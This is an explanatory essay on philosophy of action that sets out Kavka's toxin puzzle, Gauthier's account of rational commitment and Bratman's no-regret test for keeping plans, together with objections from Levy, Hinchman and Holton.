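# Bratman's objection to Gauthier on Kavka's toxin puzzle

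## Kavka's toxin offer and Gauthier's rule for keeping a commitment

The toxin puzzle is a thought experiment in the philosophy of action. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who offers a person a million dollars for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin, and who pays whether or not she later drinks it. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person could collect the money, and whether she ought to drink the toxin once she has it. David Gauthier, best known for trying to ground morality in rational self-interest, answered yes to both questions. Michael Bratman, known for his work on planning, disagrees that she ought to drink.

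The example is contrived, but the problem is common. People decide to do something and then, when the time comes, no longer think it is worth doing. Should the earlier decision still affect what they do? Anyone who builds an artificial agent that plans ahead has to answer the same question.

In his 1998 essay *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman observes that people often settle on partial plans in advance, fill them in over time and carry them out when the moment arrives. Bratman calls someone who lives this way a planning agent. An intention, in this sense, is a settled commitment to a future act. It guides further planning (a woman who intends to fly to Boston on Friday books a hotel there and turns down lunch at home). It also resists reconsideration, where reconsidering means asking again whether to do what one has already decided to do.

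### The offer

In Kavka's story, a billionaire will pay a person a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner, which she has every reason to trust, detects whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by ten the next morning, hours before the time for drinking, and she remains free to change her mind.

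So she must decide what to intend at midnight, and then decide the next afternoon whether to drink. The payment depends entirely on the midnight decision.

Her son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests that she bind herself to drink the toxin. She could promise this to someone who will never release her, sign a contract giving all her assets to the political party she likes least if she fails to drink, or hire a hit man to kill her if she doesn't. In Alfred Mele's version in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, she contracts to give her most prized possessions to her worst enemy if she doesn't drink. The billionaire's terms forbid all such incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

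The puzzle depends on these exclusions. A side bet would give her a new reason to drink in the afternoon, so she could easily intend to do it. A hypnotist would plant the intention without her deciding anything. If she forgot the terms, she would be considering a different offer. Kavka wants to know whether a person with all the facts in mind can intend to drink simply because she will be paid for intending to. In the language of the later debate, the terms rule out precommitment (a step taken now that constrains a later choice) by any outside device, leaving her only precommitment by intention.

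Suppose, for illustration, that the million is worth 100 to her and that the day of illness costs her 10. Then her four possible outcomes are these:

| | Drinks | Does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | 90 | 100 |
| Not paid | −10 | 0 |

By the afternoon, the money has either arrived or not. If it has, she ends with 90 if she drinks and 100 if she abstains. If it has not, she ends with −10 if she drinks and 0 if she abstains. Either way, she does better by 10 if she abstains, and she can work this out before midnight. So she expects to think it over and abstain, and a person who expects that does not intend to drink. The scanner finds no intention, and she ends with 0, although she would gladly have suffered the illness for the million and ended with 90.

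She can't get the full 100 by planning to intend now and change her mind after the payment. As Kavka points out, someone with that plan does not intend to drink the toxin; at most she intends to form that intention. Willpower doesn't help either. In the story, she ends up gritting her teeth near midnight and muttering that she will drink the toxin, which is not the same as intending to.

### Reasons for intending and reasons for acting

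The first of Kavka's two conclusions is about the nature of intentions. He takes them to be dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, meaning features of the act or its consequences that the agent values. She has no such reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to. If intentions were instead commands that people give themselves, she would only need to give the command at midnight. Kavka therefore considers intention only partly voluntary and compares it with belief, since a person's reasons for acting limit what she can intend just as evidence limits what she can believe.

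Kavka also concludes that reasons for intending can differ from reasons for acting. People judge an intention partly by the consequences of having it and partly by whether the intended act makes sense. These standards usually agree, but here they conflict. Kavka thinks the agent must therefore give up acting rationally, intending rationally, or some part of her rationality, such as her correct belief that she can win without drinking.

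The million is an autonomous benefit, meaning that it comes from having the intention and does not depend on carrying it out. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* sets out the diagnosis that autonomous benefits can never lead anyone to intend anything, because a person can only form an intention by considering reasons for the act itself. It also gives the usual objection, that people do form intentions for the sake of autonomous benefits, sometimes rationally. For example, a man who cannot choose between two equally good holidays may settle on one just to stop fretting. The toxin case is harder because there is no reason at all to drink the toxin when the time comes.

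Most of the later debate relies on a narrower principle, the linking principle, which forbids forming an intention that one expects it will be rational to abandon in the very circumstances one planned for. Gauthier accepts it in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, summarizing Gauthier's position, lists it among Gauthier's premises, as the claim that intending an act is rational only if one can expect that doing it will be rational. Gauthier therefore cannot say that the person offered the money should intend to drink the toxin and then rationally not drink it. She can get the money only if drinking is rational.

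Gauthier's position conflicts with what this debate calls the standard view, on which the rationality of an act depends on how the agent ranks her options at the time of acting. Tomorrow afternoon she will rank abstaining above drinking the toxin, and on the standard view that ranking is enough to make drinking it irrational.

### The harvest and the rule

Gauthier's case against the standard view starts from a story he adapts from David Hume. A farmer's crops will ripen next week and her neighbour's a week later. Both do better harvesting together than alone. The neighbour will help her if he expects her help in return, but once he has helped, returning the favour would only leave her worse off. Gauthier removes the usual reasons for returning it by supposing that she is indifferent to the neighbour and is selling up and retiring to Florida, where her reputation will not follow her. She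 would most like to receive help without giving any, then to exchange help, and least of all to harvest alone. On the standard view she will not return the help. The neighbour knows this, so he does not help her, and both harvest alone.

She could avoid this by sincerely assuring him that she will help. An insincere assurance would fail, because Gauthier stipulates that she is a poor liar and her neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. But she cannot sincerely assure him while knowing that she will have sufficient reason not to help when the time comes.

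Gauthier has an objector suggest several ways around this problem. The first is that she has some reason to return the help, but a weaker one than her reason to refuse. She already knows this, so she cannot sincerely assure him that she will help. The second is that the assurance matters more to her today, while the burden of helping will matter more when her turn comes. She can foresee this shift, so she still cannot sincerely assure him. The last is that she should make herself irrational by talking herself into the false belief that returning help is rational, because people who believe this get their crops in.

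Gauthier thinks the objector concedes the point with this last move. If the best way for her to deliberate is the one the objector calls irrational, Gauthier sees no reason to call it irrational. The objector argues that a useful way of deliberating may still select the wrong act, just as a useful belief may still be false. Gauthier denies that any standard plays the role for acts that truth plays for beliefs. He would judge ways of deliberating by their whole effect on how the agent's life goes, including the acts they make possible as well as the acts they select. For example, a farmer who honours her assurances can give them, and so gets her neighbour's help.

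Gauthier's account of which commitments she should keep centres on compatibility with intention. An act is compatible with an earlier one if the agent could have done the earlier one while intending to do the later one. Failing to use a plane ticket is compatible with having bought it, since people can buy tickets they do not intend to use. Refusing the neighbour is incompatible with having sincerely assured him.

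A rule that she must always act compatibly with her past would be too strict. Someone who sincerely promises to meet an acquaintance tomorrow, come what may, and has forgotten that she needs the day to prepare for an important interview, should break the promise. A rule that binds her only to commitments it was rational to make would be too loose. Suppose she offers $100 for an object whose owner would have taken $50. She could collect the object and then refuse to pay, on the ground that the offer was excessive and so not rational. No seller who knew that she thought this way would deal with her. Gauthier's rule falls between these two:

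1. The agent looks for an earlier commitment that rules out some act now open to her. If she finds none, she does whatever will make her life go best from here.
2. If she finds one, she estimates how well her life will go if she takes the best act compatible with it.
3. She also estimates how well her life would have gone had she made no such commitment at all.
4. If keeping the commitment is at least as good for her as never having made it, she keeps it. If it is worse, the commitment has proved foolish, and she does whatever is now best.

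Gauthier leaves out of the comparison the outcome any tempted person has in mind, which is making the commitment and then breaking it. He does so because nobody can choose that outcome as a plan. The farmer can be sincere today and change her mind later, but she cannot decide today to do both. He also holds that she must not even keep refusal open in case it later looks best, because that already amounts to a conditional intention to refuse.

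The $100 offer passes the test, provided the object is worth $100 to her, but the forgotten interview fails it. She may still keep a foolish commitment if breaking it would be worse for her, say by damaging her reputation, but then she keeps it for that reason and not because she made it. Gauthier also allows her to change her mind when her circumstances or values have shifted. He leaves open an awkward case, raised by a referee, in which the commitment delivers exactly the benefit she wanted but an unforeseen side effect still makes her worse off than if she had never made it.

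### Drinking the toxin

In Gauthier's version of Kavka's case, the toxin is due at eight in the morning, and a donor who is good at detecting sincerity replaces the scanner. With the payoffs above, keeping the commitment yields 90 and never having made it yields 0, so she should drink. The calculation leaves out the 100 she could have by pouring the toxin away. Because she knows before midnight that drinking will be rational for her, the linking principle no longer prevents her from forming the intention and collecting the money.

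Gauthier offers a comparison to those who find this mad. Suppose that just before midnight she could have herself strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin at eight. If the donor accepted this as proof of her intention, and nothing less unpleasant were available, she would surely do it. If the miserable night takes 5 off her total, she still ends with 85. Gauthier argues that it would then surely be rational just to make up her mind to drink, which spares her the night on the couch and leaves her with 90.

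The couch example shows less than Gauthier needs, because once the woman is strapped down she makes no decision at eight o'clock; the lock opens and the toxin runs in. A defender of the standard view can grant that the couch is worth its price, and that being able to make a decision and rely on it would be better still. But the defender denies that she has any reason to drink the toxin when she is free to choose and already has the million in the bank. Gauthier anticipates this reply and answers that such a view requires a rational agent to outwit her own rationality, and that he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin."

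Gauthier returned to the case in "Rethinking the Toxin Puzzle" (1998). The notes to Ken Levy (2009), *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, describe him as still comparing intending and drinking with not intending at all, and still holding that an intention can be a reason for acting. Levy also quotes a passage relevant to Kavka's comparison of intention with belief. Gauthier writes there that the benefit of holding a belief has nothing to do with whether it is true, and so gives no reason to adopt it. But he finds it plausible that the benefit of forming an intention gives a reason both to form it and, if all goes as expected, to carry it out.

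### Threats and policies

Gauthier's rule gives a different result for threats, which embarrasses him because he had defended nuclear deterrence in earlier papers. In another of his farming stories, two farms share a lane to the public road. The neighbour, whose farm lies further along, proposes to stop helping to maintain the lane, reasoning that the farmer needs it anyway and will do the work alone. She threatens to let it fall to ruin. Her first choice is to go on sharing the work, her second is to do it all herself, and her last is to have no usable lane.

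Suppose he ignores the threat. If she carries it out, she gets her worst outcome. If she had never made it, she would be maintaining the lane alone, which is better. The commitment has proved foolish, so under the rule she drops it and keeps mending the lane. The linking principle then implies that she could not have made the threat sincerely.

When an assurance works, the agent has already received the benefit by the time she faces the burdensome act she committed herself to. With a threat, she faces that act only if the threat has failed, so she has no benefit to weigh against the burden. Gauthier earlier held that an agent should carry out any commitment it was rational to make, provided that circumstances were as she had foreseen. He now thinks that an agent who carries out a failed threat on this basis ignores what she has learned, namely that the threat did not work. The same difficulty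 arises for assurances when chance determines how burdensome they are to keep.

Gauthier's rule can still justify carrying out some failed threats, because he lets agents commit themselves to policies. A firm may adopt a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. When retaliating in a particular case would lose it money, the firm should compare how it does under the policy with how it would have done had it never adopted the policy. Suppose each threat that works is worth 3 to the firm and each failed threat costs 8 to carry out. After nine successes and one failure, the firm is 19 ahead even if it retaliates, so retaliating is rational. The same retaliation can be irrational if the firm has made only a single threat, so an agent who expects to make many threats has good reason to adopt the policy.

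Gauthier holds, however, that no policy can include an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the agent if it failed, because the harm would then exceed everything the policy had gained her. He also suspects that threats are worthwhile only against people who are less than fully rational.

Derek Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, tests this with two people on a desert island. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave the other. The victim's only defence is to become someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that ignoring even this threat would be rational. Under his revised view, the victim may normally hand over the coconut. But benefits already received still count in the comparison, and Parfit objects that if they had been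 large enough, the victim would still have to refuse and die.

### Levy's objection and the charge of self-defeat

Levy agrees with Gauthier that intending to drink is rational, and that the whole course of intending and then drinking is better than doing neither, but he denies that this makes the drinking rational. Gauthier calls the course rational because its outcome is better than that of the alternative course. Levy argues that, by the same standard, drinking is rational only if its outcome is better than that of not drinking, and it plainly isn't. To resist this, Gauthier needs an argument that if a course is rational, each of its parts is too, even those that would be irrational if judged on their own. Levy finds no such argument in Gauthier's work. Even if agents do better overall by sticking to good courses of action, some of those courses may contain irrational acts.

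This is a strong objection to the inference, though the appeal to parity comes close to restating the standard view, and Gauthier has an argument against that view. If each act must be judged by its own consequences, an agent who knows she will choose this way can neither exchange help with her neighbour nor collect the million. She does worse by the same measure that was supposed to make her acts rational. Gauthier rejects the reply that she still does as well as a rational person can, and that the billionaire has merely chosen to reward other people. He argues that rationality is supposed to be how a person selects among the things she is able to do, which include drinking the toxin, and not a handicap like weak arms.

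Gauthier argues that the standard view makes rational deliberation self-defeating, though he concedes that the view contains no formal inconsistency. He thinks it is a mistake to accept such an account if another avoids the self-defeat. His own account avoids it only in part, because an agent who follows his rule cannot sincerely make an apocalyptic threat, even when making one would have saved her from serious misfortune. He admits this at the end of the paper, and in a footnote he allows that he should perhaps claim only to minimise the self-defeat.

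The comparison still favours Gauthier in the harvest and toxin cases if we are assessing a way of deliberating, but Levy is assessing an act. The woman deciding whether to drink the toxin has her million either way, so she does not gain the money by drinking. Gauthier can tell her that she is better off than if she had never formed the intention. She may agree but ask how that bears on whether she should drink now, and this is where Bratman disagrees with Gauthier.

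## Bratman's objection and his no-regret test

Bratman thinks Gauthier's comparison is irrelevant to whether the agent should drink the toxin now. But he cannot defend this view by dismissing earlier decisions altogether, because his own theory of planning requires giving them some weight. In his 1998 essay, he looks for a rule that would have a person keep some of the plans she would now prefer to drop, but still not drink the toxin.

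### What plans are for

Bratman gives two reasons why people settle things in advance. They have limited time and attention for reasoning, so they can't start from scratch whenever a decision comes up. They also need to predict their own actions in order to coordinate them. The woman flying to Boston on Friday can sensibly book a hotel only if she can count on being on the plane, and she has to be able to count on that without understanding in detail the mental processes that will lead her to board it.

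An animal may act on its desires and beliefs without ever planning in this sense. For people, planning is a means that is useful for almost any project. Bratman therefore treats when to keep a plan as a question of instrumental rationality, which he judges relative to the agent's own ends and values, whatever they are.

These reasons support plans that are fairly stable but can still change. Someone who has prepared for a job interview with Jones and finds Smith conducting it may well need to rethink. Bratman sets surprises like this aside. He is interested in cases, such as the toxin offer, where everything turns out as the agent planned for and she knew from the start that she would rank some other act above the planned one when the time came.

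### Sophistication and resolution

Gauthier and Bratman both accept the linking principle. Holton's lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009) quote Bratman's version, which is roughly this. Suppose an agent deliberates on Monday and rationally settles on doing A on Wednesday if circumstances C hold, and she expects to have rational control on Wednesday over whether she does A. Then she does not believe on Monday that, if C holds on Wednesday, she should rationally give up this intention and do something else.

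The clause about control limits the principle to someone who will be free to choose, so it does not apply to the woman on Gauthier's couch.

A planner who combines the linking principle with the standard view follows the strategy known as sophistication. She predicts how she will rank her options at each later choice, rules out any plan she would by then prefer to abandon, and picks the best of the plans that remain. Offered the million, she foresees that she will prefer abstaining to drinking, so she rules out the plan to drink and gets nothing.

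Resolution keeps the linking principle and gives up the standard view. The agent carries out a plan that was best when she adopted it, even if she now ranks another option higher, unless her information or basic values have since changed unexpectedly. The philosopher Edward McClennen calls this resolute choice. A resolute agent can intend to drink the toxin because she expects that drinking it will be rational, and then she drinks it. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* names McClennen and Gauthier as the most prominent dissenters from the common opinion that an ordinary rational person could not form the intention just by deciding to.

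Gauthier's revised rule differs slightly from resolution because a resolute agent carries out some failed threats that Gauthier now tells her to drop. The two have the same result in the toxin case, and Bratman's objection applies to both.

### An agent's place in time

Bratman spreads the offer over three days. The agent has to form the intention on Monday, the money arrives on Tuesday, and the time for drinking is Wednesday. His argument against drinking can be laid out like this:

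1. On Wednesday she chooses among the acts open to her on Wednesday, and her choice can affect only what comes after it.
2. By then the money has either arrived or not, and nothing she does on Wednesday will change that.
3. So all that depends on her choice is whether she is ill for a day, and she would rather not be.
4. The value of having the intention was a reason to form it on Monday. By Wednesday she has either received that value or missed it, whatever she does next, so it gives her no reason to drink.
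5. Nothing unexpected has happened, and at no later time will she come to rank drinking above abstaining.
6. She therefore has a reason to abstain and no reason to drink, and she should abstain.

A defender of the standard view would leave out the remark about how she will rank the acts later, because her ranking on Wednesday would be enough. Bratman needs the remark because he thinks an earlier plan can sometimes override a present ranking.

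Bratman objects that resolution neglects the fact that people are "temporally and causally located", a phrase that Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, quotes from the essay. Holton puts the complaint more bluntly, saying that a strongly resolute agent is more like a machine locked into its plan than like someone deciding what to do.

Gauthier can accept much of this. He does not think that drinking on Wednesday brings about the payment on Tuesday. He and Bratman disagree about which outcomes she should compare. With the same payoffs as before, Gauthier compares the 90 she gets by intending and drinking with the 0 she would have had if she had not formed the intention. Bratman compares the 90 with the 100 she gets if she now abstains.

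Bratman can agree with Gauthier that nobody can rationally plan on Monday to get the 100. But on Wednesday the agent isn't choosing a plan for the three days. She has the money, and she can simply leave the glass in front of her alone. Gauthier wants her to compare drinking with never having formed the intention, but that alternative is no longer available to her.

Suppose she drinks, and someone asks her why. She can answer that she is better off than if she had never intended to drink. This is true, but it would be just as true if she had poured the toxin away, so it can't be what favours drinking. To make it count in favour of drinking, Gauthier has to fall back on the first principle in MacIntosh's list of his premises, that the correct way of deliberating determines which acts are rational. Bratman's argument assumes that a reason for choosing one act over another must concern something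 that still depends on the choice. This is very plausible on Wednesday, when the money is already in the bank, but Gauthier denies it, so the argument does not refute his principle.

Another suggestion is that by intending on Monday to drink, she has made herself a promise. Levy rejects this because an intention is not a promise she is obliged to keep. Bratman also does not count an intention as an extra reason for the act. He explains in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005) that people normally form intentions based on how they rank their options, so treating the intention as a separate reason would normally count the same considerations twice.

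### Ann's second beer

The argument so far would allow Bratman to adopt sophistication. He doesn't because of the example of Ann, which Bruxvoort (2023) quotes at length in *Resolution and Resolve*. Ann likes fine beer with dinner and a good book afterwards, but after more than one beer she can't concentrate on the book. Before dinner she prefers one beer and the book to more beer and no book. Every evening, after her first beer, she briefly prefers a second to reading. After dinner her original preference returns.

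| | Ranks first | Ranks second |
|---|---|---|
| Before dinner | One beer and a book | A second beer and no book |
| At dinner, after one beer | A second beer and no book | One beer and a book |
| After dinner | One beer and a book | A second beer and no book |

Ann knows all of this in advance, so she learns nothing new when her ranking changes. She also doesn't feel compelled by the new preference. If she did, the case would be about whether she can control herself. But she is free to stop at one and has to decide whether to do so.

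According to sophistication, she can't even rationally plan to stop after one beer. She foresees that at dinner she will prefer to have a second. On the standard view, ordering it will then be rational, and by the linking principle she can't rationally intend to do otherwise. So she drinks the second beer and loses the book, although both before and after dinner she prefers an evening with one beer and the book. Holton likewise says the trouble with sophistication is that the agent will give in to temptation.

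In Ann's case, resolution gives what Bratman regards as the right answer. Her plan of one beer and a book was best when she made it and nothing unexpected has happened, so she keeps to it. But resolution also requires the other woman to drink the toxin. Bratman wants an account on which Ann keeps her plan and the other woman drops hers, even though each now ranks some other act above the planned one, as she expected she would.

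The argument from an agent's place in time does not count against Ann's plan. At dinner she can affect only what comes next, but that includes the rest of the evening. The benefit of her plan is still to come, and she will lose it if she orders the second beer. In the toxin case, the benefit had already come on Tuesday. So Bratman can hold that reasons for acting must concern what the agent can still affect, while denying that her ranking at the moment of choice always settles what she should do.

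### The two clauses of the test

Bratman's alternative is the no-regret test. It applies when an agent has a plan, things have gone as she expected, and she now prefers to do something else. She considers two possible futures:

- If she keeps to the plan, will she be glad at plan's end that she did?
- If she abandons the plan, will she wish at plan's end that she had kept to it?

If the answer to both is yes, then, other things being equal, she should keep to the plan even though she now prefers to abandon it. Both answers have to be yes. For example, a man might have planned to walk home but now prefer to take the bus, and he would be content afterwards either way. He would be glad to have walked, but he would not regret taking the bus, so he may as well take it.

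Plan's end is the time after the plan has run its course, when Ann can look back on the whole of it. Hinchman, in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, describes it as the point beyond which her attitude to the act will not change. The result of the test depends on when she looks back. Halfway through her second beer, she is probably enjoying it and regrets nothing. If she turns it down, she may regret that for the next ten minutes. Her regret or satisfaction bears on whether she should have kept to the plan only after dinner, when her ranking has changed back.

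The words "other things being equal" mean that two yes answers create a presumption in favour of the plan, which weightier considerations may defeat. Suppose Ann's host has opened a rare bottle in her honour and would be badly hurt if she refused a glass. Her expected regret about the book would still count against drinking, but the host's feelings might outweigh it. Bratman adds in his 2005 paper that the presumption lapses if the agent distrusts how she formed the plan.

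At the table, nothing unexpected has happened, and Ann now prefers a second beer to her book. On the standard view she would order it, but on Bratman's view she also considers how she will feel after dinner. If she stops at one beer, she will be reading, as she will then want to be, and will be glad she kept to her plan. If she orders another, she won't be able to follow her book and will regret the drink. Her plan passes both parts of the no-regret test and nothing else is at stake, so she keeps it.

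Suppose that the other woman has somehow formed the intention to drink the toxin and received the million dollars on Tuesday. On Wednesday she prefers not to drink. She thinks ahead to the end of the week, when any illness will be over. If she drinks the toxin, she will look back on a day of pain that gained her nothing and will not be glad she drank it. If she doesn't drink it, she will be healthy and rich and will not wish she had. So her present preference stands, and she should abandon the intention.

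The no-regret test takes a later standpoint, but it compares only the options the agent had when she acted. On Wednesday she could follow the plan, or skip the bad day and still keep the million. A defender of Gauthier might reply that at the end of the week she will surely be glad to have had a million for one bad day. She will be if she compares the whole course from Monday onwards with turning down the offer, but the test concerns her decision on Wednesday, when turning down the offer was no longer an option.

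Hinchman shows the difference by changing the offer. If the billionaire paid for drinking the toxin rather than for intending to drink it, she could easily form the intention. She might waver when she saw the glass, but she could steady herself by thinking that she would not regret drinking it. Drinking would leave her with 90 and refusing would leave her with 0, so both answers would be yes. The toxin and the illness are the same in both offers, but the money now depends on what she does on Wednesday.

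### Why later regret should count

One could ask why Ann's view after dinner should prevail over her view at dinner, since both are hers and she has to act at dinner. Bratman appeals to her concern for her own future, not to the number of times at which she prefers the book. Bruxvoort cites a passage in which he says that simply recognising that one's life extends over time requires some such concern. In the 2005 paper Bratman goes further and says that a planning agent normally identifies with how she will see things later. When she knows that she would regret acting on her present ranking, that ranking loses its usual authority over what she should do, and the presumption in favour of her plan stands.

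He also says there that a present ranking normally defeats an earlier policy, and that sticking to the policy anyway would be "policy worship". Ann's plan survives because she expects to regret abandoning it. When she expects no such regret, she can change her mind.

This makes it reasonable for Ann to take her later self into account, but it does not show that she should follow her later view. A person can care about how she will feel after dinner and still think that the immediate pleasure matters more. The argument is most convincing when, as in Ann's case, the present preference is brief and the later one lasts.

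### Why she never gets the million

So far the test covers only what the woman with the million should do if she already has the intention. Under the linking principle, Bratman can't advise her to form it on Monday, take the money on Tuesday and refuse to drink on Wednesday, even though this would bring her the full 100.

On Monday she can already run the no-regret test. She expects to be free to choose on Wednesday, in exactly the circumstances she is now planning for. She would regret drinking and would not regret abstaining, so she concludes that on Wednesday she should rationally abandon any intention to drink. But by the linking principle, a person who believes this has not rationally settled on drinking. The terms of the offer exclude irrational ways of getting the intention, so the billionaire's detector finds no intention and she gets no money. Hinchman also reads Bratman this way,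 taking the no-regret condition to explain why a person can form the intention in a temptation case but not in a toxin case. Bratman (2017) keeps something close to the linking principle in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, where he holds that someone who plans rationally at least implicitly supposes that it will be rationally permissible to carry out the plan when the time comes.

The same principle allows Ann to plan to stop at one beer. She can tell before dinner that stopping will pass the test, so she expects that keeping to her plan will be rational. She therefore gets the evening she wanted, which a sophisticated agent would miss.

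In the toxin puzzle, however, Bratman's agent does no better than a sophisticated one. Both end with 0, while Gauthier's agent drinks the toxin and ends with 90. Gauthier's charge of self-defeat therefore still applies to Bratman's agent here.

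## Applying the no-regret test to harder cases

The no-regret test is easy to apply to Ann and the woman offered the million, because both can predict how they will feel afterwards and neither has reason to distrust that feeling. The test is harder to apply when a person expects regret but thinks the regret will be mistaken.

### Regret after a change of heart

Hinchman imagines someone who is about to join a cult that she knows will reprogram her to hate her parents, though that isn't why she is joining. She still loves them, so she plans to spend a week with them first and show her love as plainly as she can. She hopes this will help them see that the later change is not their fault. She expects to start regretting the visit soon afterwards and never stop.

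The plan seems sensible. But suppose she starts to waver as the week approaches, because it would be much easier to act as though she already hated them. At plan's end, she will not be glad she went if she makes the visit, nor wish she had gone if she stays away. As in the toxin case, the test therefore implies that she should drop the plan. Hinchman thinks this is plainly wrong, because she faces an ordinary temptation and does well to resist it.

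Bratman can partly defend his test by pointing out that it applies only to someone who now prefers to abandon her plan, so a daughter who never wavers can visit her parents because she wants to. But in Hinchman's case the daughter does waver, and she can foresee that she will. The linking principle then implies that she could not rationally plan the visit.

Bratman's test would get some cases wrong if it ignored all regret that results from a change in outlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) sets aside people who change so much that none of their large-scale concerns survive, since for them inconsistency over time may be inevitable. The new cult member might be such a person. But Hinchman points out that people sometimes ought to take a change of outlook into account. A woman who despises the suburbs, but expects to see them differently once she has children,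 might be foolish to ignore this when she buys a house. By contrast, a man who expects to end up depressed and destitute like his parents, convinced that all his efforts were pointless, need not give up his plans now.

Hinchman's repair replaces the regret a person expects with the regret she projects. To project, in his sense, is to look back from an imagined future that continues the thinking behind the plan, whether or not that future will arrive. The daughter pictures a later self who still understands what she owed her parents and is glad she honoured it while she could, though she does not expect to become that person. Hinchman (2015) connects this with storytelling in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, where he says that someone who forms an intention expects her acting self to be "swept along" by a story she is taking part in.

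Hinchman also changes what the regret is about. A person must not project regret at having trusted the earlier self who formed the intention, which Hinchman calls trust-regret. She can't require of every plan that she will never regret the act itself, because any act may turn out badly in ways nobody foresaw. He compares trust-regret to a person's regret at having gone along with a co-worker who took her arm, proposed a tour of the premises, and turned out to be drawing her into a scheme. The regret must also be fair, and it would be unfair for her to blame herself for trusting a plan if she could not have foreseen what made it foolish. When an embittered old man resents nearly everything he did in his youth, Hinchman calls that self-recrimination, which has no bearing on whether the younger man should have kept his plans.

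The repair gives the right answer about the visit and still rules out drinking the toxin, since the drinker would later ask how she could have trusted an intention to make herself ill for nothing. But it makes the test easier to abuse. How Ann will feel after dinner is a matter of fact, and she can use past evenings to correct a wrong prediction. She can't check a projection this way. Hinchman describes an addict who has resolved to quit but plans one more purchase. The addict projects a future in which he does not regret it, because anyone who cared about him would not want to see him in such pain. Hinchman accepts that the plan is stable from the addict's point of view. That may be acceptable in a theory of what intentions are, but Bratman's test is supposed to help someone decide whether to keep a plan, and she could use it to approve almost any plan if she can choose the future from which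 she looks back.

It seems better to keep expected regret in the test, but let the agent discount it when she has good reason to think it will come from something other than the merits of what she did. The cult's reprogramming gives the daughter such a reason. But to discount the regret, she has to rely on her present judgement, which the test is supposed to check.

### Leaving the question closed

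So far the agent has always reopened the question of whether to go through with her plan. Holton thinks it can be rational not to reopen it, and he distinguishes two versions of the linking principle:

- **Weak:** I shouldn't form an intention if I now believe that, when the time comes, I should rationally reconsider it and revise it.
- **Strong:** I shouldn't form an intention if I now believe that I should rationally revise it if I were to reconsider it when the time comes.

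Unlike the weak version, the strong version forbids any plan that a person would reasonably abandon if they reconsidered it, even if they have good reason not to reconsider. The strong version follows from the weak one only if we add the principle that people ought to reconsider whenever doing so would reasonably lead them to change their minds.

In Holton's counterexample to the strong version, an officer defending a ship sees from his instruments that an attack is coming from somewhere within a 30-degree arc to the north-east. If he waited and did the calculations, he could find the attacker's exact position and respond with a single missile. But he expects further attacks that will need his attention, so he decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the best moment comes, and turns to other things. If he reconsidered at that moment, he would work out the position and fire one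 missile instead, so the strong version rules out his plan. Yet the plan is a good one, because the time it saves him is worth the extra missiles.

Holton defends people who never reconsider their plan, even though they would change their minds if they did. He calls it irrational to reconsider, conclude that one should change the plan, and then stick to it anyway. He also suggests that reconsidering may take more than noticing that the other option looks attractive. This is his answer to the worry that a stray thought could undo a resolution.

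Holton then applies this to the toxin. People may be built so that they cannot form the intention, but that would not show that forming it is irrational. He suggests considering how we would raise children in a world with many toxin offers. We already teach children not to reconsider what to do once they have made a promise or knowingly led someone to rely on them. With similar training, a person might decide on Monday to drink the toxin and then drink it on Wednesday without reconsidering. She would end with 90, and if it is rational for her not to reconsider, she would not violate the weak version.

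The training might well be worth having, but the missile case gives it little support. The officer leaves his question closed because answering it would take time he needs for something else. The woman with the toxin already knows what she would conclude, and reaching that conclusion on Wednesday would take a few seconds, so she saves almost no time by keeping the question closed. The reason to have the training is the money it brings in beforehand, so Holton needs something like Gauthier's claim that a good way of deliberating makes the acts it leads to rational.

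Bratman agrees that people often should not reconsider their plans, and his 2005 paper defends a presumption against doing so. But he does not think this is enough to explain willpower. In his 2017 essay, he objects to Holton that people facing temptation often do reconsider. Someone at a party who is already wondering whether to have another drink can't use the advice not to reconsider. She needs a reason to refuse the drink that still holds after she has thought about it, and the no-regret test is supposed to provide one.

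### Why the later view should prevail

Ann expects to regret the second beer, but at dinner she still has to decide how much that matters. Holton suggests that regret is evidence of a substantial mistake about what to choose, and does not itself make the choice formally mistaken. This fits the cult case, because hatred that a cult has instilled is no evidence that the visit was a mistake. But it also turns the test into a rule of thumb. If Ann's regret matters only because it shows that the book was worth more than the beer, she could weigh the book against the beer at dinner without thinking about regret.

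Bratman wants the later view to have more authority than that, and he has changed his mind about where the authority comes from. In addition to claiming that planning agents identify with their later views, he offered another argument in 2005. A person's general policy of having one glass of wine at dinner organises her conduct over months or years, whereas her preference for a second glass "just this once" concerns only the present evening. The policy therefore has the stronger claim to represent where she stands. Bratman returned to how intentions bear on reasons in "The Interplay of Intention and Reason" (2013), first given at a conference for Gauthier. By 2017, he had decided that his earlier attempts to give the resolution priority over the present ranking did not cover enough cases.

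Elijah Millgram explains the reason for these changes in a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*. Bratman's early argument from limited time and attention justifies a general habit of leaving plans alone, but it doesn't justify keeping a particular plan when the agent can see that she would do better by changing it. Bratman therefore needed a reason that would be available on each occasion.

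He looks for it in self-governance, which he understands as acting from one's own practical standpoint, meaning the ends, plans and policies that settle where one stands. In the 2017 essay, someone resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party that night. She knows that at the party she will think it better to drink heavily, and will regret it later if she does. If she keeps her resolution, she acts against her judgement at the time, which looks like a failure to govern herself. If she drops it, she breaks the connections between earlier and later intentions that hold a planned activity together. So she seems to fail at self-governance either way, although people usually think of willpower as a clear case of it.

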